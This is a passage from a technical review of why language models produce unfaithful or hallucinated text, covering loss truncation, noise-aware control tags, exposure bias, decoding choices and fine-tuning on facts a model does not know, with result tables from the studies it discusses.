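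These results do not confirm the advantage of ignoring words. At 50%, the two methods produced about the same share of supported sentences, and ignoring words led to more copying. At 70%, the model that ignored words produced the most supported sentences but also the most false entities, and its ROUGE score fell sharply. Cao and colleagues explain that a model trained this way never learns what to write in place of the words it ignores.

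### Changing the loss or cleaning the data

Flores and Cohan compared truncation with data cleaning on the same BART model, first examining why ordinary truncation left so many errors. After one pass through the training data, references with unsupported names, dates or numbers had a higher average loss than the others on all five datasets, but the two groups overlapped too much for any cutoff to separate them. Most words in a reference are neither names nor numbers, and these other words dominate its total loss.

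Their fine-grained version therefore adds up the loss on names, dates and numbers only, and drops the whole example if the sum is above the cutoff. The table gives the share of outputs with at least one unsupported name, date or number, with the ROUGE score in parentheses. The columns for standard training and the two kinds of deletion repeat the error rates given earlier.

| Dataset | Standard training | Loss truncation | Fine-grained truncation | Sentences deleted | Whole examples deleted |
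|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cochrane | 69.3% (44.7) | 42.7% (37.6) | 20.6% (21.8) | 42.1% (33.7) | 37.1% (31.9) |
| MedEasi | 35.7% (45.7) | 4.6% (47.3) | 7.0% (45.1) | 7.0% (47.5) | 9.7% (44.4) |
| ASSET | 17.0% (86.0) | 14.2% (77.7) | 6.9% (unclear) | 12.8% (81.7) | 22.3% (85.1) |
| CNN/DM | 68.1% (29.9) | 58.8% (29.0) | 61.3% (29.7) | 32.0% (34.5) | 66.7% (30.4) |
| XSum | 76.9% (35.2) | 72.6% (36.4) | 75.5% (34.5) | 70.0% (34.9) | 69.3% (34.8) |

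(The paper's ROUGE score for fine-grained truncation on ASSET is identical to the one for MedEasi, probably through a copying error.)

A form of truncation had the lowest error rate on the two medical datasets and ASSET, and a form of cleaning had the lowest on the two news datasets. The cleaning methods had an advantage because they removed exactly what the evaluation counts. Truncation did as well or better on MedEasi without this advantage, although differences of two or three points there could be due to chance.

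The most striking figure, 20.6% on Cochrane, is less impressive than it looks, because a model that writes garbled text may simply include fewer names and dates. ROUGE fell by half, and QuestEval, an automatic measure of faithfulness based on question answering, fell from 0.546 to 0.446. In the paper's sample output, the model, unlike several others, does not invent a date for the evidence, but it refers to "transabdominal amniotics", which is not a treatment.

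Flores and Cohan suggest that fine-grained truncation did worse on MedEasi and the two news datasets because the references in those datasets were noisier. But they found unsupported names, dates or numbers in 68 of 100 Cochrane references and 74 of 100 CNN/DM references, a difference too small to explain such different results.

Differences in loss better explain where fine-grained truncation works. It reduced errors substantially on the datasets where unsupported names, dates and numbers had a much higher average loss than supported ones after one pass of training: Cochrane (1.59 and 0.33), MedEasi (2.07 and 0.44) and ASSET (3.39 and 0.30). The gap was small on CNN/DM (1.84 and 1.45). On XSum, where truncation hardly reduced errors, the unsupported ones had the lower loss (0.95 and 1.35), probably because this BART model had already been trained on XSum.

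The experiment does not show whether the two remedies remove the same errors, because no model combined truncation with cleaned data. The two kinds of truncation also used different cutoff settings on three of the datasets.

### Rare but correct words

A correct word can have a high loss. Cao and colleagues give the example of a summary that requires arithmetic on numbers in the article. The article supports the result, but a model that cannot do the arithmetic will give it as low a probability as an invented figure. If the loss then ignores such examples, the model never learns to do the arithmetic.

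Li, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Error Norm Truncation*, point out that a low probability can also mean that there were many good ways to continue, or that the model has not trained for long enough. They try to separate these cases from errors by looking at the words that the reference did not use. Their score, the error norm, is the distance between the model's probabilities and a perfect prediction of the reference word w:

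√((1 − p(w))² + Σ p(v)²), where v runs over all other words.

Suppose the model gives the reference word a probability of 0.02, for a loss of 3.9. If the remaining 0.98 is spread evenly over 98 other words, the score is 0.985. If it all goes to one other word, the score is 1.386. The loss is the same in both cases, but the score is higher when the model strongly favors one other word.

Li, Xu and colleagues tested this on a million English–French sentence pairs, adding pairs whose "translation" was just a copy of the English. The table gives BLEU scores, with noise as a percentage of the original data.

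| Added noise | Likelihood | Loss truncation | Error norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.5 | 36.5 | 36.7 |
| 10% | 34.9 | 33.2 | 33.3 |
| 20% | 33.2 | 32.5 | 33.8 |
| 30% | 30.6 | 31.5 | 33.3 |
| 50% | 28.6 | 29.4 | 32.4 |

The error norm helped considerably with heavy noise. With 10% noise, both kinds of truncation did worse than ordinary training, which is consistent with the objection if they discarded useful examples. *Don't Take It Literally* also finds that loss truncation handles heavy noise poorly, but it reports slight gains on clean or moderately noisy data, so it is unclear how much truncation hurts performance when there is little noise to remove.

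These results may not carry over to unsupported details in summaries. When a reference translation is an untranslated copy, a trained model gives high probability to a different next word. When a headline includes "Thursday" and the article gives no day, the model may spread its probability evenly over the seven days. The error norm of "Thursday" would then be about 0.93, which would suggest a harmless choice between good alternatives. Still, when Li, Xu and colleagues marked the unsupported words in Kang and Hashimoto's 300 headlines, the error norm separated those words from the others more clearly than the loss did. Their summarization experiment reports only ROUGE, so it does not show whether the output became more faithful.

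Cao and colleagues provide more direct evidence on what a loss-based method discards. They let BART reject any name, date or number in a reference, for a penalty, instead of predicting it. Rejection is worthwhile when predicting the item would give a high loss. Using the same decoder, 39.1% of the new model's sentences were supported, compared with 34.6% for the likelihood model. The new model did not lower ROUGE or copy more.

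They then presented it with 835 entities from another model's summaries, which people had already labeled.

| Entity | Number | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Supported by the article | 583 | 13.0% |
| Unsupported but true | 118 | 25.4% |
| Unsupported and false | 134 | 77.6% |

The objection is therefore partly right. Most entities were supported, so the 13% of supported entities that the model rejected made up about 76 of its 210 rejections, or more than a third. A higher penalty reduced the share of true entities rejected from about 15% to 6.8%, but it also reduced the share of false entities rejected, to 68.7%.

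The middle row shows that the model accepted most details that were true but missing from the article, presumably because it could predict them from what it had already learned. A method based on loss may therefore make output more factual while leaving much of it unfaithful.

### Telling the model which references are noisy

Filippova measures noise by comparing two models with the same architecture, one conditioned on the source and the other a plain language model trained only on the references. If the source supports a word, the conditioned model should predict it better, even if the word is rare. If the plain model predicts the word better, the source probably did not help.

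Suppose a WikiBio infobox lists a person's profession as writer but gives no nationality, and the reference calls the person "a french writer". After "a", the model with the source predicts "writer" and gives "french" almost no probability, while the plain model gives some probability to every nationality. A reference's noise score is the share of its words that the model with the source fails to predict and that the plain model rates as more probable than the model with the source does.

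Filippova keeps the noisy references and adds control tags, like CTRL's, that mark five levels of noise. She always generates with the tag for the least noise. In the London example, such tags would distinguish the thirty references that include a year from the rest, and with likelihood training the model would learn to add years under one tag and leave them out under the other.

Three people rated each model's output for 200 infoboxes. A simpler version of the method scored noise by the share of a reference's words missing from the infobox.

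| Model | Faithful | Faithful or mostly faithful | Infobox facts per sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tags | 51% | 67% | 4.5 |
| Tags from word overlap | 76% | 82% | 4.3 |
| Tags from comparing models | 66% | 80% | 4.5 |

With tags from the model comparison, faithfulness improved while the number of facts stayed the same, so the improvement did not come from leaving facts out. The loss and the references were also unchanged. Likelihood training can therefore produce more faithful text from noisy data if the model has a way to distinguish noisy references from the rest.

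Training on only the cleanest 20% of the references worked less well. On PARENT, an automatic measure that compares output with both the table and the reference, precision barely changed (from 75.9 with all the data to 76.3), but recall fell from 42.0 to 37.7. There was no control trained on a random 20%, so recall may have fallen only because the dataset was smaller.

### Recent losses for fine-tuning language models

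Large language models learn a great deal before fine-tuning, so using their own confidence to guide it has become more attractive. *Beyond Log Likelihood* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) compared training objectives across eight models and 27 benchmarks. One objective replaces the log loss, −ln p, with −p, which gives less weight to words that the model assigns a low probability. Objectives of this kind consistently beat log loss where the model was strong before fine-tuning, but log loss did better where the model was weak.

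Like truncation, the −p objective favors what most references do. In the London example, only 30 of the 100 references include a year, so a model minimizes the objective by never adding one. If 60 included a year, the model would minimize it by always adding one.

The *Palmyra x6 Technical Report* (2026) describes using this idea to fine-tune a 744-billion-parameter model. The training loss multiplies each word's log loss by the probability the model gives that word, which changes the parameters in the same direction as minimizing −p would. A second term keeps the model close to its original version, because the weighting alone tends to make it drift.

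*Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, notes that probability or loss alone cannot easily distinguish difficult reasoning steps from noise. One method it describes gives extra weight to words that the model assigns a low probability while assigning a high probability to another word. Li, Xu and colleagues discard these same words as errors. Such a word may be what the model needs to learn if the data has been carefully checked, but it may be a mistake if the data is noisy. The model's probabilities look the same in both cases, so whether to give these words extra weight or discard them depends on how clean the references are.

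*PRISM* (Xu, Zheng and Song, 2026) instead uses outside information about the references. It labels each sentence of a training response by its risk of being unsupported, then adds a term to the loss that reduces the model's confidence in the factual words of high-risk sentences. HHEM, an automatic detector, estimated how often each model's output was supported by its input text. The table includes NOVA, which keeps ordinary likelihood training but filters out examples unfamiliar to the model.

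| Model | Ordinary fine-tuning | PRISM | NOVA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 94.5 | 95.0 | 94.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 94.8 | 95.1 | 94.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 88.1 | 89.8 | 84.1 |

PRISM's gains are small. On Qwen3-4B, it beat ordinary fine-tuning by half a point when the new term had a weight of 0.1. Lowering the weight to 0.01 reduced the score to 92.6, below ordinary fine-tuning, and raising it to 0.5 or 1 gave 94.5. The gain is therefore much smaller than the variation between settings. Ordinary fine-tuning also already scores about 95 on this test, which leaves little room for improvement.

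*Token-Level Off-Policy Learning for Faithful Generation Under Distribution Shift* (2026) replaces next-word prediction. It makes small changes to reference summaries, such as turning "November" into "October", and trains the model to classify each word as correct or corrupted. This directly teaches the model that a fluent word can be wrong. However, a word counts as correct if it matches the original reference, so an unsupported detail already in the reference would still be labeled correct.

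## Training on correct prefixes, and errors introduced by decoding

Changing the loss does not remove teacher forcing, another feature of likelihood training. When a model learns to predict the tenth word of a reference, it is given the reference's first nine words, even if it would have written different ones. This causes exposure bias, because in use the model must continue from its own prefix (the words so far), including any mistakes. Training prefixes are correct only in the sense that they come from the reference, which may itself contain claims the source does not support.

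Suppose an article reports that Marie Keller, a chemist in Basel, has won a prize, and the reference begins "Marie Keller, a Basel chemist". After "Marie", the model gives "Keller" a probability of 90% and "Curie" 8%. In training, the loss on this word is only 0.11, and the next prediction starts from "Marie Keller" regardless. During generation, a decoder that samples will sometimes choose "Curie". The model must then continue from "Marie Curie" when the source article is about someone else, a combination that never occurred in training. In the pretraining data, that name is often followed by something like "the physicist who discovered radium", so one wrong surname can lead to a wrong profession and an invented discovery. The model could also follow the article and write "a Basel chemist", which would leave a single error. The harm from exposure bias therefore depends on how much the model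 relies on its own earlier words rather than the source.

### Translation outside the training domain

Wang and Sennrich (2020), in *On Exposure Bias, Hallucination and Domain Shift in Neural Machine Translation*, looked for this effect in translation from German to English. They trained models on medical texts and tested them on other medical texts and on four unfamiliar domains: IT, law, the Koran and subtitles. Each model first learned by likelihood. Some then went through minimum risk training, in which the model samples four translations ỹ of each source x and adjusts its parameters to reduce their expected loss:

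Σ P(ỹ | x) × Δ(ỹ, y)

The four probabilities P are rescaled to sum to one, and Δ is one minus the sample's BLEU score against the reference y. The prefixes now come from the model, and the reference is used only to score the samples.

Two native German speakers rated the translations, and counted a translation as a hallucination if it was at least partly fluent but its content was unrelated to the source. Label smoothing, in the table, is a common adjustment that keeps a model from assigning too much probability to the reference word.

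| Training | Hallucinated, unfamiliar domains | Hallucinated, medical | BLEU, unfamiliar domains | BLEU, medical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 35% | 2% | 9.7 | 58.3 |
| Likelihood, then minimum risk | 29% | – | 10.2 | 58.4 |
| Likelihood with label smoothing | 33% | 1% | 11.2 | 58.9 |
| The same, then minimum risk | 26% | – | 12.0 | 58.8 |

Each figure for the unfamiliar domains comes from 500 translations, and both reductions are statistically significant. On medical text, minimum risk training left BLEU almost unchanged.

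The likelihood model's hallucinations often resemble text from medicine leaflets. It translated a verse about not listening to those who deny the truth as "Do not drive or use machines." The model with minimum risk training produced "Do not apply to dleugner", garbling the German word for a denier. Raters found the second translation neither fluent nor adequate, so it did not count as a hallucination. Some of the reduction in hallucinations therefore comes from translations that are still wrong but no longer fluent.

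Wang and Sennrich also compared the probabilities that a model gave to each word of the reference translation and of a random medical sentence of the same length. On unfamiliar domains, the likelihood model gave the reference a clearly higher probability only for the first few words. After that the two probabilities were about the same, so a decoder that has begun the wrong sentence loses almost no probability by finishing it. Minimum risk training widened the gap between the two sentences. On medical text, the likelihood model gave the first words of the reference a much larger advantage, so it seldom began the wrong sentence.

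The design only partly isolates exposure bias. Minimum risk training also scores whole sentences instead of single words, adds further training, and may reduce the influence of noisy data. If a reference doesn't match its source, all four samples get similarly low scores and the model learns little from the pair. A control with extra likelihood training would have ruled out the added training as an explanation. Another control could have kept the word-by-word loss and changed only the prefixes.

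If minimum risk training had removed exposure bias completely and done nothing else, exposure bias would account for 6 of the 35 percentage points, or 7 of the 33, about a fifth of the hallucinations. Its share could be larger, because four samples per sentence may not remove it completely, or smaller, because the new objective may have reduced hallucinations in other ways. The change of domain had a much larger effect, raising the hallucination rate from 1% or 2% to about a third. It may also explain some of the reliance on earlier words. If a model trained on medical texts cannot interpret a verse from the Koran, its best basis for predicting the next word is the English it has already written.

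### How fast errors accumulate

Arora, El Asri and colleagues (2022), in *Why Exposure Bias Matters*, treat the mismatch as a problem in imitation learning, where a learner copies an expert's recorded actions. A car that has learned only from a good driver has never seen how to get back onto the road. In text, each word is an action and the prefix is the situation. If a model's average error per word on correct prefixes is ε, its total error over T words of its own text lies between two limits:

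Tε ≤ total error ≤ T²ε

The lower limit applies when one error does not lead to others, and the upper limit applies when the first error makes every later word wrong. For example, a model that makes its first mistake with a probability of 1% at each word and never recovers will write about 2 wrong words in a 20-word sentence and about 7 in a 40-word sentence. If its errors did not lead to others, it would write 0.2 and 0.4 wrong words on average.

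Arora and colleagues measured this growth in a small version of GPT-2 as it continued 20,000 passages from Wikipedia. A second GPT-2, fine-tuned on Wikipedia, stood in for the expert, and the error at each word was the KL divergence between the two models' predictions. They report that the total error grew almost quadratically with length, but it stayed close to the lower limit. When the decoder always chose the most probable word, the total was about 61% higher than it would have been with no accumulation. The upper limit for a text of 500 words is 500 times the total with no accumulation.

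The excess error also depended on the decoder. It was 70% for beam search with five candidates, 39% for ordinary sampling and 25% for sampling at a temperature of 1.2. (Temperature controls randomness. At 0 the decoder always picks the most likely word, and above 1 it picks unlikely words more often than the model's probabilities imply.) Text with less excess error was generally less repetitive and used a larger vocabulary.

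These measurements don't assess faithfulness, because the model had no source text. The decoder with the least excess error produced varied, fluent text, but it continued a passage about a Civil War blockade with an invented arrest of General Grant at the "Battle of Camp Amish". The expert was also a trained model and may predict poorly on strange text, so some of the measured error may come from the expert rather than the model being tested.

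### One model, several decoders

*Faithfulness-Aware Decoding Strategies for Abstractive Summarization* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2023) varied only the decoding method. The study used published BART models for XSum and CNN/DM and generated summaries in five ways. Greedy decoding takes the most probable word at each step. Beam search kept the ten most probable partial summaries, and nucleus sampling used a probability threshold of 90%.

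The other two methods use automatic measures of faithfulness. Reranking scores the finished candidates from beam search and picks the highest-scoring one. Lookahead completes the summary from each possible next word, then favors words whose completions resemble the article. For each method and dataset, three people rated each of 200 summaries. The table gives the share that at least two of them found free of factual errors.

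| Decoder | XSum | CNN/DM |
|---|---|---|
| Nucleus sampling | 32.0% | 81.5% |
| Greedy | 45.0% | 92.5% |
| Beam search | 43.5% | 98.0% |
| Beam search with reranking | 49.5% | 98.5% |
| Beam search with lookahead | 56.5% | 98.5% |

On XSum, the same parameters gave rates that differed by 24.5 points. Lookahead also increased copying in the summaries, but Wan and colleagues calculate that its relative gain in faithfulness over beam search (30%) was about four times the relative loss in originality (7%).

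The XSum result weakens any conclusion that attributes a rate of unfaithful output to a model without mentioning its decoder. For example, GPT-2's rate was 19 points higher than that of its dialogue references, and Dziri and colleagues suspected that their sampling method contributed but did not test it. Nucleus sampling lowered BART's faithfulness by 13 points compared with greedy decoding, although Dziri and colleagues' threshold of 60% allows less randomness and would probably have lowered it less. The XSum result also shows that BART could write faithful summaries of many of these articles, but the usual decoders selected different ones.

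A wider search can help or harm, so no fixed correction for the decoder is possible. For summaries, beam search did about as well as greedy decoding on XSum and better on CNN/DM. For translations from unfamiliar domains, Wang and Sennrich found that a wider search made hallucination more common. Their model trained on likelihood with label smoothing hallucinated in 27% of translations with greedy decoding, 33% with a beam of four and 39% with a beam of fifty. Switching from a beam of four to greedy decoding helped about as much as minimum risk training did, although the greedy figure rests on only 200 translations. When a model gives a stock sentence about medicines nearly the same probability as the right translation, a wider search is more likely to keep the stock sentence and rank it first. On familiar articles, the most probable text is more often sound.

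Temperature often makes little difference to how much recent language models hallucinate. Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026), in *HalluHard*, asked models difficult questions and checked their claims against the sources they cited. Claude Opus 4.5's hallucination rate was 60.0% at temperature 0 and 59.6% at temperature 1, while GLM-4.7's was 77.1% and 77.5%.

In *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?*, Roig (2026) asked 35 models about people and things that did not appear in the documents provided. At each model's best temperature, the rate of invented answers ranged from 1% to 78%, so the choice of model mattered far more than temperature. The temperature results favor temperature 0, although Roig concludes that it can increase invented answers for most models. A temperature above 0 gave the lowest rate in 53% of the settings tested, but three of the four temperatures tested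 were above 0, so one of those three would come out best about 75% of the time if temperature had no effect.

Temperature mattered more for overgeneralization, a subtle error in which a summary states a study's result too broadly, for instance by turning a finding about the participants into a claim about people in general. In *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) found that the odds of a broad conclusion were 76% lower at temperature 0 than at 0.7.

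### Do current models build on their own mistakes?

The most direct evidence comes from an experiment that deliberately introduced errors. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a dictionary that assigned numbers to common words. At every turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. They replaced the model's earlier answers with a history containing a chosen share of errors. They counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to the previous total, even if that total was wrong.

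Accuracy at turn 100 fell as the share of planted errors in the history rose. Accuracy also fell somewhat as an error-free history grew longer, which shows that length has a separate effect. Larger models were at least as sensitive to the planted errors as smaller ones, but the errors did not affect models that reason at length before answering.

The dictionary resembles a source, so the task is somewhat like faithful generation. However, the result does not show that teacher forcing is responsible. Sinha and colleagues suggest that a model trained to predict likely text will continue an error-filled history with more errors. In that case the model is imitating a kind of text it saw in training, rather than making errors because the history is unlike its training data, as exposure bias would imply.

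Reasoning does not always protect models from mistakes in their context. *Contextual Drag* (2026) reports how models did on competition mathematics when the context included mistaken work and an external signal that it was wrong. On one set of problems, the accuracy of GPT-OSS-120B, a reasoning model, fell from 66.2% to 25.0%, while Nemotron-32B's fell only from 83.8% to 76.9%.

The evidence from ordinary conversation is less direct. Fan and colleagues found that hallucination became more common over three turns in questions about law, medicine and research. On the research questions, models repeated between 4% and 20% of their incorrect first-turn references in later turns. Fan and colleagues take this as a sign that models build on their mistakes. But follow-up questions may also be harder, and hallucination became less common in the coding conversations, where the task tended to narrow.

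There is also evidence that language models can recover from errors in the prefix, which Arora and colleagues cite from *Exposure Bias versus Self-Recovery* (2019). *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) argues that errors build up unevenly, because most words follow almost automatically from grammar and context and only a few key words carry much risk of error. In the prize example, "Keller" is such a word. On this view, the risk grows more with the number of names, dates and other uncertain choices in a text than with its length.

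### Training on a model's own text

An early remedy for exposure bias was scheduled sampling, which puts some of the model's own words into the prefixes during training. On-policy distillation is now the widely used method. In ordinary distillation, a student model learns from text written by a stronger teacher model, so it again sees only good prefixes. *Backtracking When It Strays* (2026) derives the same worst-case quadratic growth of error for such a student. In on-policy distillation, the student writes the text and the teacher gives its own probabilities for the next word at each point. If the student writes "Marie Curie", those probabilities can teach it how to return to what the article says.

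A common objective is the KL divergence with the two models in reverse order:

KL(student, teacher) = average of ln(S(y)/T(y)) over the student's own outputs y

S(y) and T(y) are the probabilities that the student and the teacher assign to the whole output. *Trust Region On-Policy Distillation* (2026) explains that this objective heavily penalizes the student for generating outputs that are improbable under the teacher, but hardly penalizes it for leaving out outputs the teacher might have generated. Likelihood training mainly penalizes those omissions instead.

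*DistillLens* (2026) reports that on-policy methods give better results than training on fixed text from the teacher, but are slower. *Train Where the Quantized Model Goes* (2026) uses an on-policy method to restore reasoning ability in heavily compressed models. Better reasoning may not make summaries more faithful, but on-policy training would allow a cleaner test of exposure bias than minimum risk training did. Researchers could keep the teacher and the word-by-word loss the same, change only which model writes the prefixes, and have people rate how faithful the output is to its source.

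On-policy distillation cannot correct errors that the student learns from the teacher. If the teacher adds unsupported details to its summaries, a student that matches it perfectly will add them just as often, however well it recovers from its own mistakes.

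## Fine-tuning on facts the model does not know

Training on a stronger model's text can cause errors even when everything in the text is true. *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (Gekhman, Yona et al., 2024) gives the example "Where is Benedict located?", for which the dataset's correct answer is Hubbard County. Before fine-tuning, Google's PaLM 2-S language model gave answers such as Louisiana and Texas, but never Hubbard County. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains a pretrained model to increase the likelihood of example responses, would train it to give an answer that neither the question nor its stored knowledge supports. A model that already knew the answer would learn only how to phrase it. The cause therefore lies in the combination of data and model, and checking the data alone cannot reveal it.

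Most experiments on fine-tuning with unknown facts give the model no source, so they measure factual errors rather than unfaithfulness. They look for errors that fine-tuning adds, whereas Kalai and colleagues analyze errors that remain after pretraining because the model saw a fact only once.

### Known and unknown facts

Gekhman and colleagues tested PaLM 2-S's knowledge by prompting it with each question ten times, each time with a different set of worked examples. For each prompt, they collected the model's most probable answer and 16 sampled ones. They called a fact unknown if all 170 answers were wrong, which was the case for 36% of the dataset.

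They then fine-tuned the model on datasets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts, and tested it on other questions. The harm depended on how long the model was trained. At the best checkpoint, after 5 to 10 passes through the data, the model had learned most of the known examples but few of the unknown ones, and removing the unknown examples made almost no difference to accuracy. After 50 passes, it had learned all the examples, and the accuracy of a model trained on equal numbers of known and unknown facts had fallen from 43.0% to 38.8%.

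They also trained on one kind of fact at a time. The last column of the table gives accuracy on test questions that the original model always answered correctly.

| Facts in the training data | Accuracy, best checkpoint | Accuracy, 50 passes | Well-known facts, 50 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always recalled | 40.5% | 40.0% | 98.4% |
| Sometimes recalled | 43.6% | 43.2% | 97.5% |
| Recalled only in sampled answers | 39.2% | 35.4% | 73.5% |
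| Unknown | 37.5% | 25.8% | 55.8% |

At the best checkpoint, all four models still answered at least 95% of the well-known questions correctly. Long training on unknown facts therefore made the model fail on facts it could previously recall. Facts that the model sometimes recalled were better training data than facts it always recalled, mainly because they improved its accuracy on other half-known facts.

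Accuracy across the runs with mixed data was close to a linear function of what the model had learned:

Accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3K − 8.3U

K and U are the known and unknown examples the model has learned, each as a share of the training set. If half the data is unknown, learning that half lowers accuracy by about 4 points, close to the drop from 43.0% to 38.8%. Accuracy also fell on kinds of questions missing from the training data, so learning where unfamiliar places are could cause errors about who founded a company. Gekhman and colleagues conclude that the model probably learns a general tendency to give answers that its knowledge does not support.

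### A habit of guessing

A model can lower its loss on unfamiliar examples without learning any of them. Suppose the correct answer to every unfamiliar multiple-choice question is B or C, equally often. A model that gives B and C a probability of one half each has an average loss of ln 2, or 0.69, compared with 1.39 if it spreads its probability evenly over A to D. Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, call this an intelligent "blind guess". As with the unsupported year in the London example, the model learns how often something occurs but not when.

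Kang and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B on multiple-choice questions, with the answers to unfamiliar questions split evenly between B and C. As test questions became less familiar, the model's predictions approached the same split. When they trained a second model with those answers spread evenly over all four letters, its predictions on unfamiliar test questions approached an even spread too. Both models favored the correct letter on familiar questions.

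They also changed the answers to unfamiliar questions in a trivia training set to "I don't know". The resulting model gave that reply more often as questions became less familiar. A control model was trained with the same number of "I don't know" labels on randomly chosen questions. Its replies did not vary with familiarity, so the effect depends on which questions have the label.

Gekhman and colleagues tried the same relabeling on their half-unknown dataset. At the best checkpoint, the model answered 58.7% of the test questions and got 61.8% of those right. Wrong answers fell from 57.0% to 22.4% of all questions, but correct answers also fell, from 43.0% to 36.3%.

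Blind guessing explains what a model does when it has no answer, but not so easily why PaLM 2-S began to miss questions it had always answered correctly.

### Damage to stored facts

In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) propose that new facts interfere with similar facts already stored. They repeated the earlier experiment on open models. Qwen 2.5 1.5B's accuracy on well-known facts outside the training data peaked at 93%, then fell by about 15 points as the model learned 8,000 unknown facts. Accuracy stayed stable when the training data contained only known facts.

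Researchers tested the explanation by teaching the model which countries invented places belong to. Some places had realistic names, such as "Bergadena", made from Bergamo and Pasadena. Others had random codes, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". Teaching the model a million facts about places with realistic names lowered its accuracy on real places by 39 points, but codes never lowered it by more than 4 points. With 10,000 facts, the drop grew steadily from 2.1 points for codes to 10.3 for realistic names, with mixtures of the two in between.

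This is good evidence against a shortage of capacity, because the model learned a million facts about codes with little damage. It is weaker evidence against a guessing habit, because a habit learned on random codes may not extend to questions about Milan, and the test covered only well-known facts, where guessing should do the least harm. Both effects could occur together.

*Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* also found that training on unknown facts in one reasoning task did more harm to tasks with similar wording than to tasks with the same meaning. Accuracy fell by 16.6% on tasks with similar wording but a different meaning, and by only 6.7% on tasks with the same meaning but different wording. The damage also depended on how concentrated the unknown facts were. Even a small number of unknown examples of one kind, such as facts about people's university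 subjects, did more damage when every training example of that kind was unknown than when the same number was mixed with known ones.

The damage is partly reversible. When a model trained only on unknown facts was given a final round of training on known facts, which made up 20% of all the data, its accuracy came close to that of a model trained only on known facts. Mixing the same known facts in throughout training worked less well. Since the test used other facts, much of the knowledge had probably become harder to recall rather than disappeared.

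The damage done by fine-tuning on unknown facts also depends on the training method. To preserve what the model already knew, Kaplan and colleagues added a penalty to the loss for departing from the predictions of a copy of the model saved early in fine-tuning. This reduced the drop from about 15 points to 2, and the model learned the new facts almost as well as without the penalty.

### Learning from better-informed models

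Developers often fine-tune a model on responses from a system that knows more. In *FLAME* (Lin, Gao and colleagues, 2024), Llama 2 7B wrote biographies with and without retrieved documents. An automatic check found 55.4% of the claims correct with retrieval and 39.1% without. Lin and colleagues then fine-tuned the model on each set of biographies and tested it without retrieval. The model trained on the retrieval-aided biographies got 35.7% of its claims correct, compared with 37.9% for the other model. Both made about 13 correct claims per biography, but the first made 23.7 errors and the second 21.8. The test covered only 183 people, so this small difference is weak evidence of harm, but the more accurate training data clearly did not help.

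Wee and Baghdadi (2024), in *Exploring the Knowledge Mismatch Hypothesis*, fine-tuned LLaMA 7B on two datasets of trivia questions. They labeled each question with the correct answer if a chosen model had produced it and with "I don't know" otherwise. The chosen model was LLaMA 7B itself for one dataset and the larger LLaMA 13B for the other. The larger model's labels led to 125% more wrong answers on average across five lengths of training, which they take as confirmation that mismatched knowledge causes hallucination.

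The larger model knew more answers, however, so its dataset contained fewer "I don't know" labels. After five passes, the model trained on that dataset answered 1,569 more test questions than the other model. Of the additional answers, 861 were correct and 708 were wrong. It may have hallucinated more only because it abstained less. A control like Kang and colleagues', with equal numbers of "I don't know" labels in both datasets, would separate the two explanations.

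### Rewriting responses to match the model's knowledge

Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026), in *Stick to What You Know*, moved from short answers to ordinary instruction data. They used 3,468 prompts with human-written responses from Open Assistant, a public collection of conversations, to fine-tune Qwen3-4B. Their method, Recall Rewrite, adjusts each response to what the base model can recall:

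1. GPT-5 mini splits the response into claims and marks those that require knowledge not given in the prompt.
2. It writes five questions about each marked claim, and the base model answers each question twice.
3. GPT-5 mini judges whether each answer supports the claim, contradicts it or is unrelated.
4. A claim counts as known if at least two questions receive a supporting answer and no more than two receive a contradicting one.
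5. GPT-5 mini rewrites the response without the unknown claims, or replaces it with a refusal if too little remains.

In one response, the method deleted the correct statement that dark matter makes up about 85% of the matter in the universe, because the base model gave the figure as 27% in all ten of its answers. Overall, the method removed 20.6% of the claims that required knowledge and turned 302 responses into refusals.

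The classification makes mistakes. It removed the claim that Warsaw became the capital of Poland-Lithuania in 1596 because three of the ten answers named the wrong city, even though nine gave the right year. Seven refusals replaced responses from which the method had removed no claims.

Becker and colleagues tested the fine-tuned models on WildHalu, a set of 500 varied topics, and on biographies of 500 people. An automatic checker compared the models' claims with web pages or Wikipedia. The table includes a replication of the SFT stage from Lin and colleagues' method, which trains on the model's own text for prompts that require facts. It also includes a filter from *Balancing Truthfulness and Informativeness with Uncertainty-Aware Instruction Fine-Tuning* (2025), which removes claims the base model is uncertain about. The percentages exclude refusals.

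| Training responses | WildHalu: claims supported | WildHalu: refusals | Biographies: claims supported | Biographies: refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 76.6% (8,059) | 2 | 36.0% (5,061) | 4 |
| Model's own text | 73.0% (7,882) | 6 | 34.0% (5,066) | 6 |
| Uncertain claims removed | 81.2% (8,111) | 0 | 45.1% (5,043) | 3 |
| Recall Rewrite | 84.2% (6,157) | 55 | 56.2% (2,561) | 252 |

Training on the model's own text did not help, perhaps because that text contains false claims. Recall Rewrite gave the highest percentages, but its model refused to write half of the biographies and made about half as many supported claims about people.

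This comparison changes both the claims and the number of refusals in the training data. A separate experiment by Becker and colleagues comes closer to isolating the effect of unknown claims. They made three datasets with the same prompts, each with 1,777 answers and 302 refusals, and varied how many of the claims that required knowledge were already known to the model.

| Known claims | Claims per training answer | WildHalu: supported | WildHalu: refusals | Biographies: supported | Biographies: refusals |
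|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 12.6 | 79.0% | 22 | 39.1% | 4 |
| 50% | 13.8 | 78.7% | 45 | 39.5% | 13 |
| 100% | 16.5 | 84.7% | 97 | 51.8% | 214 |

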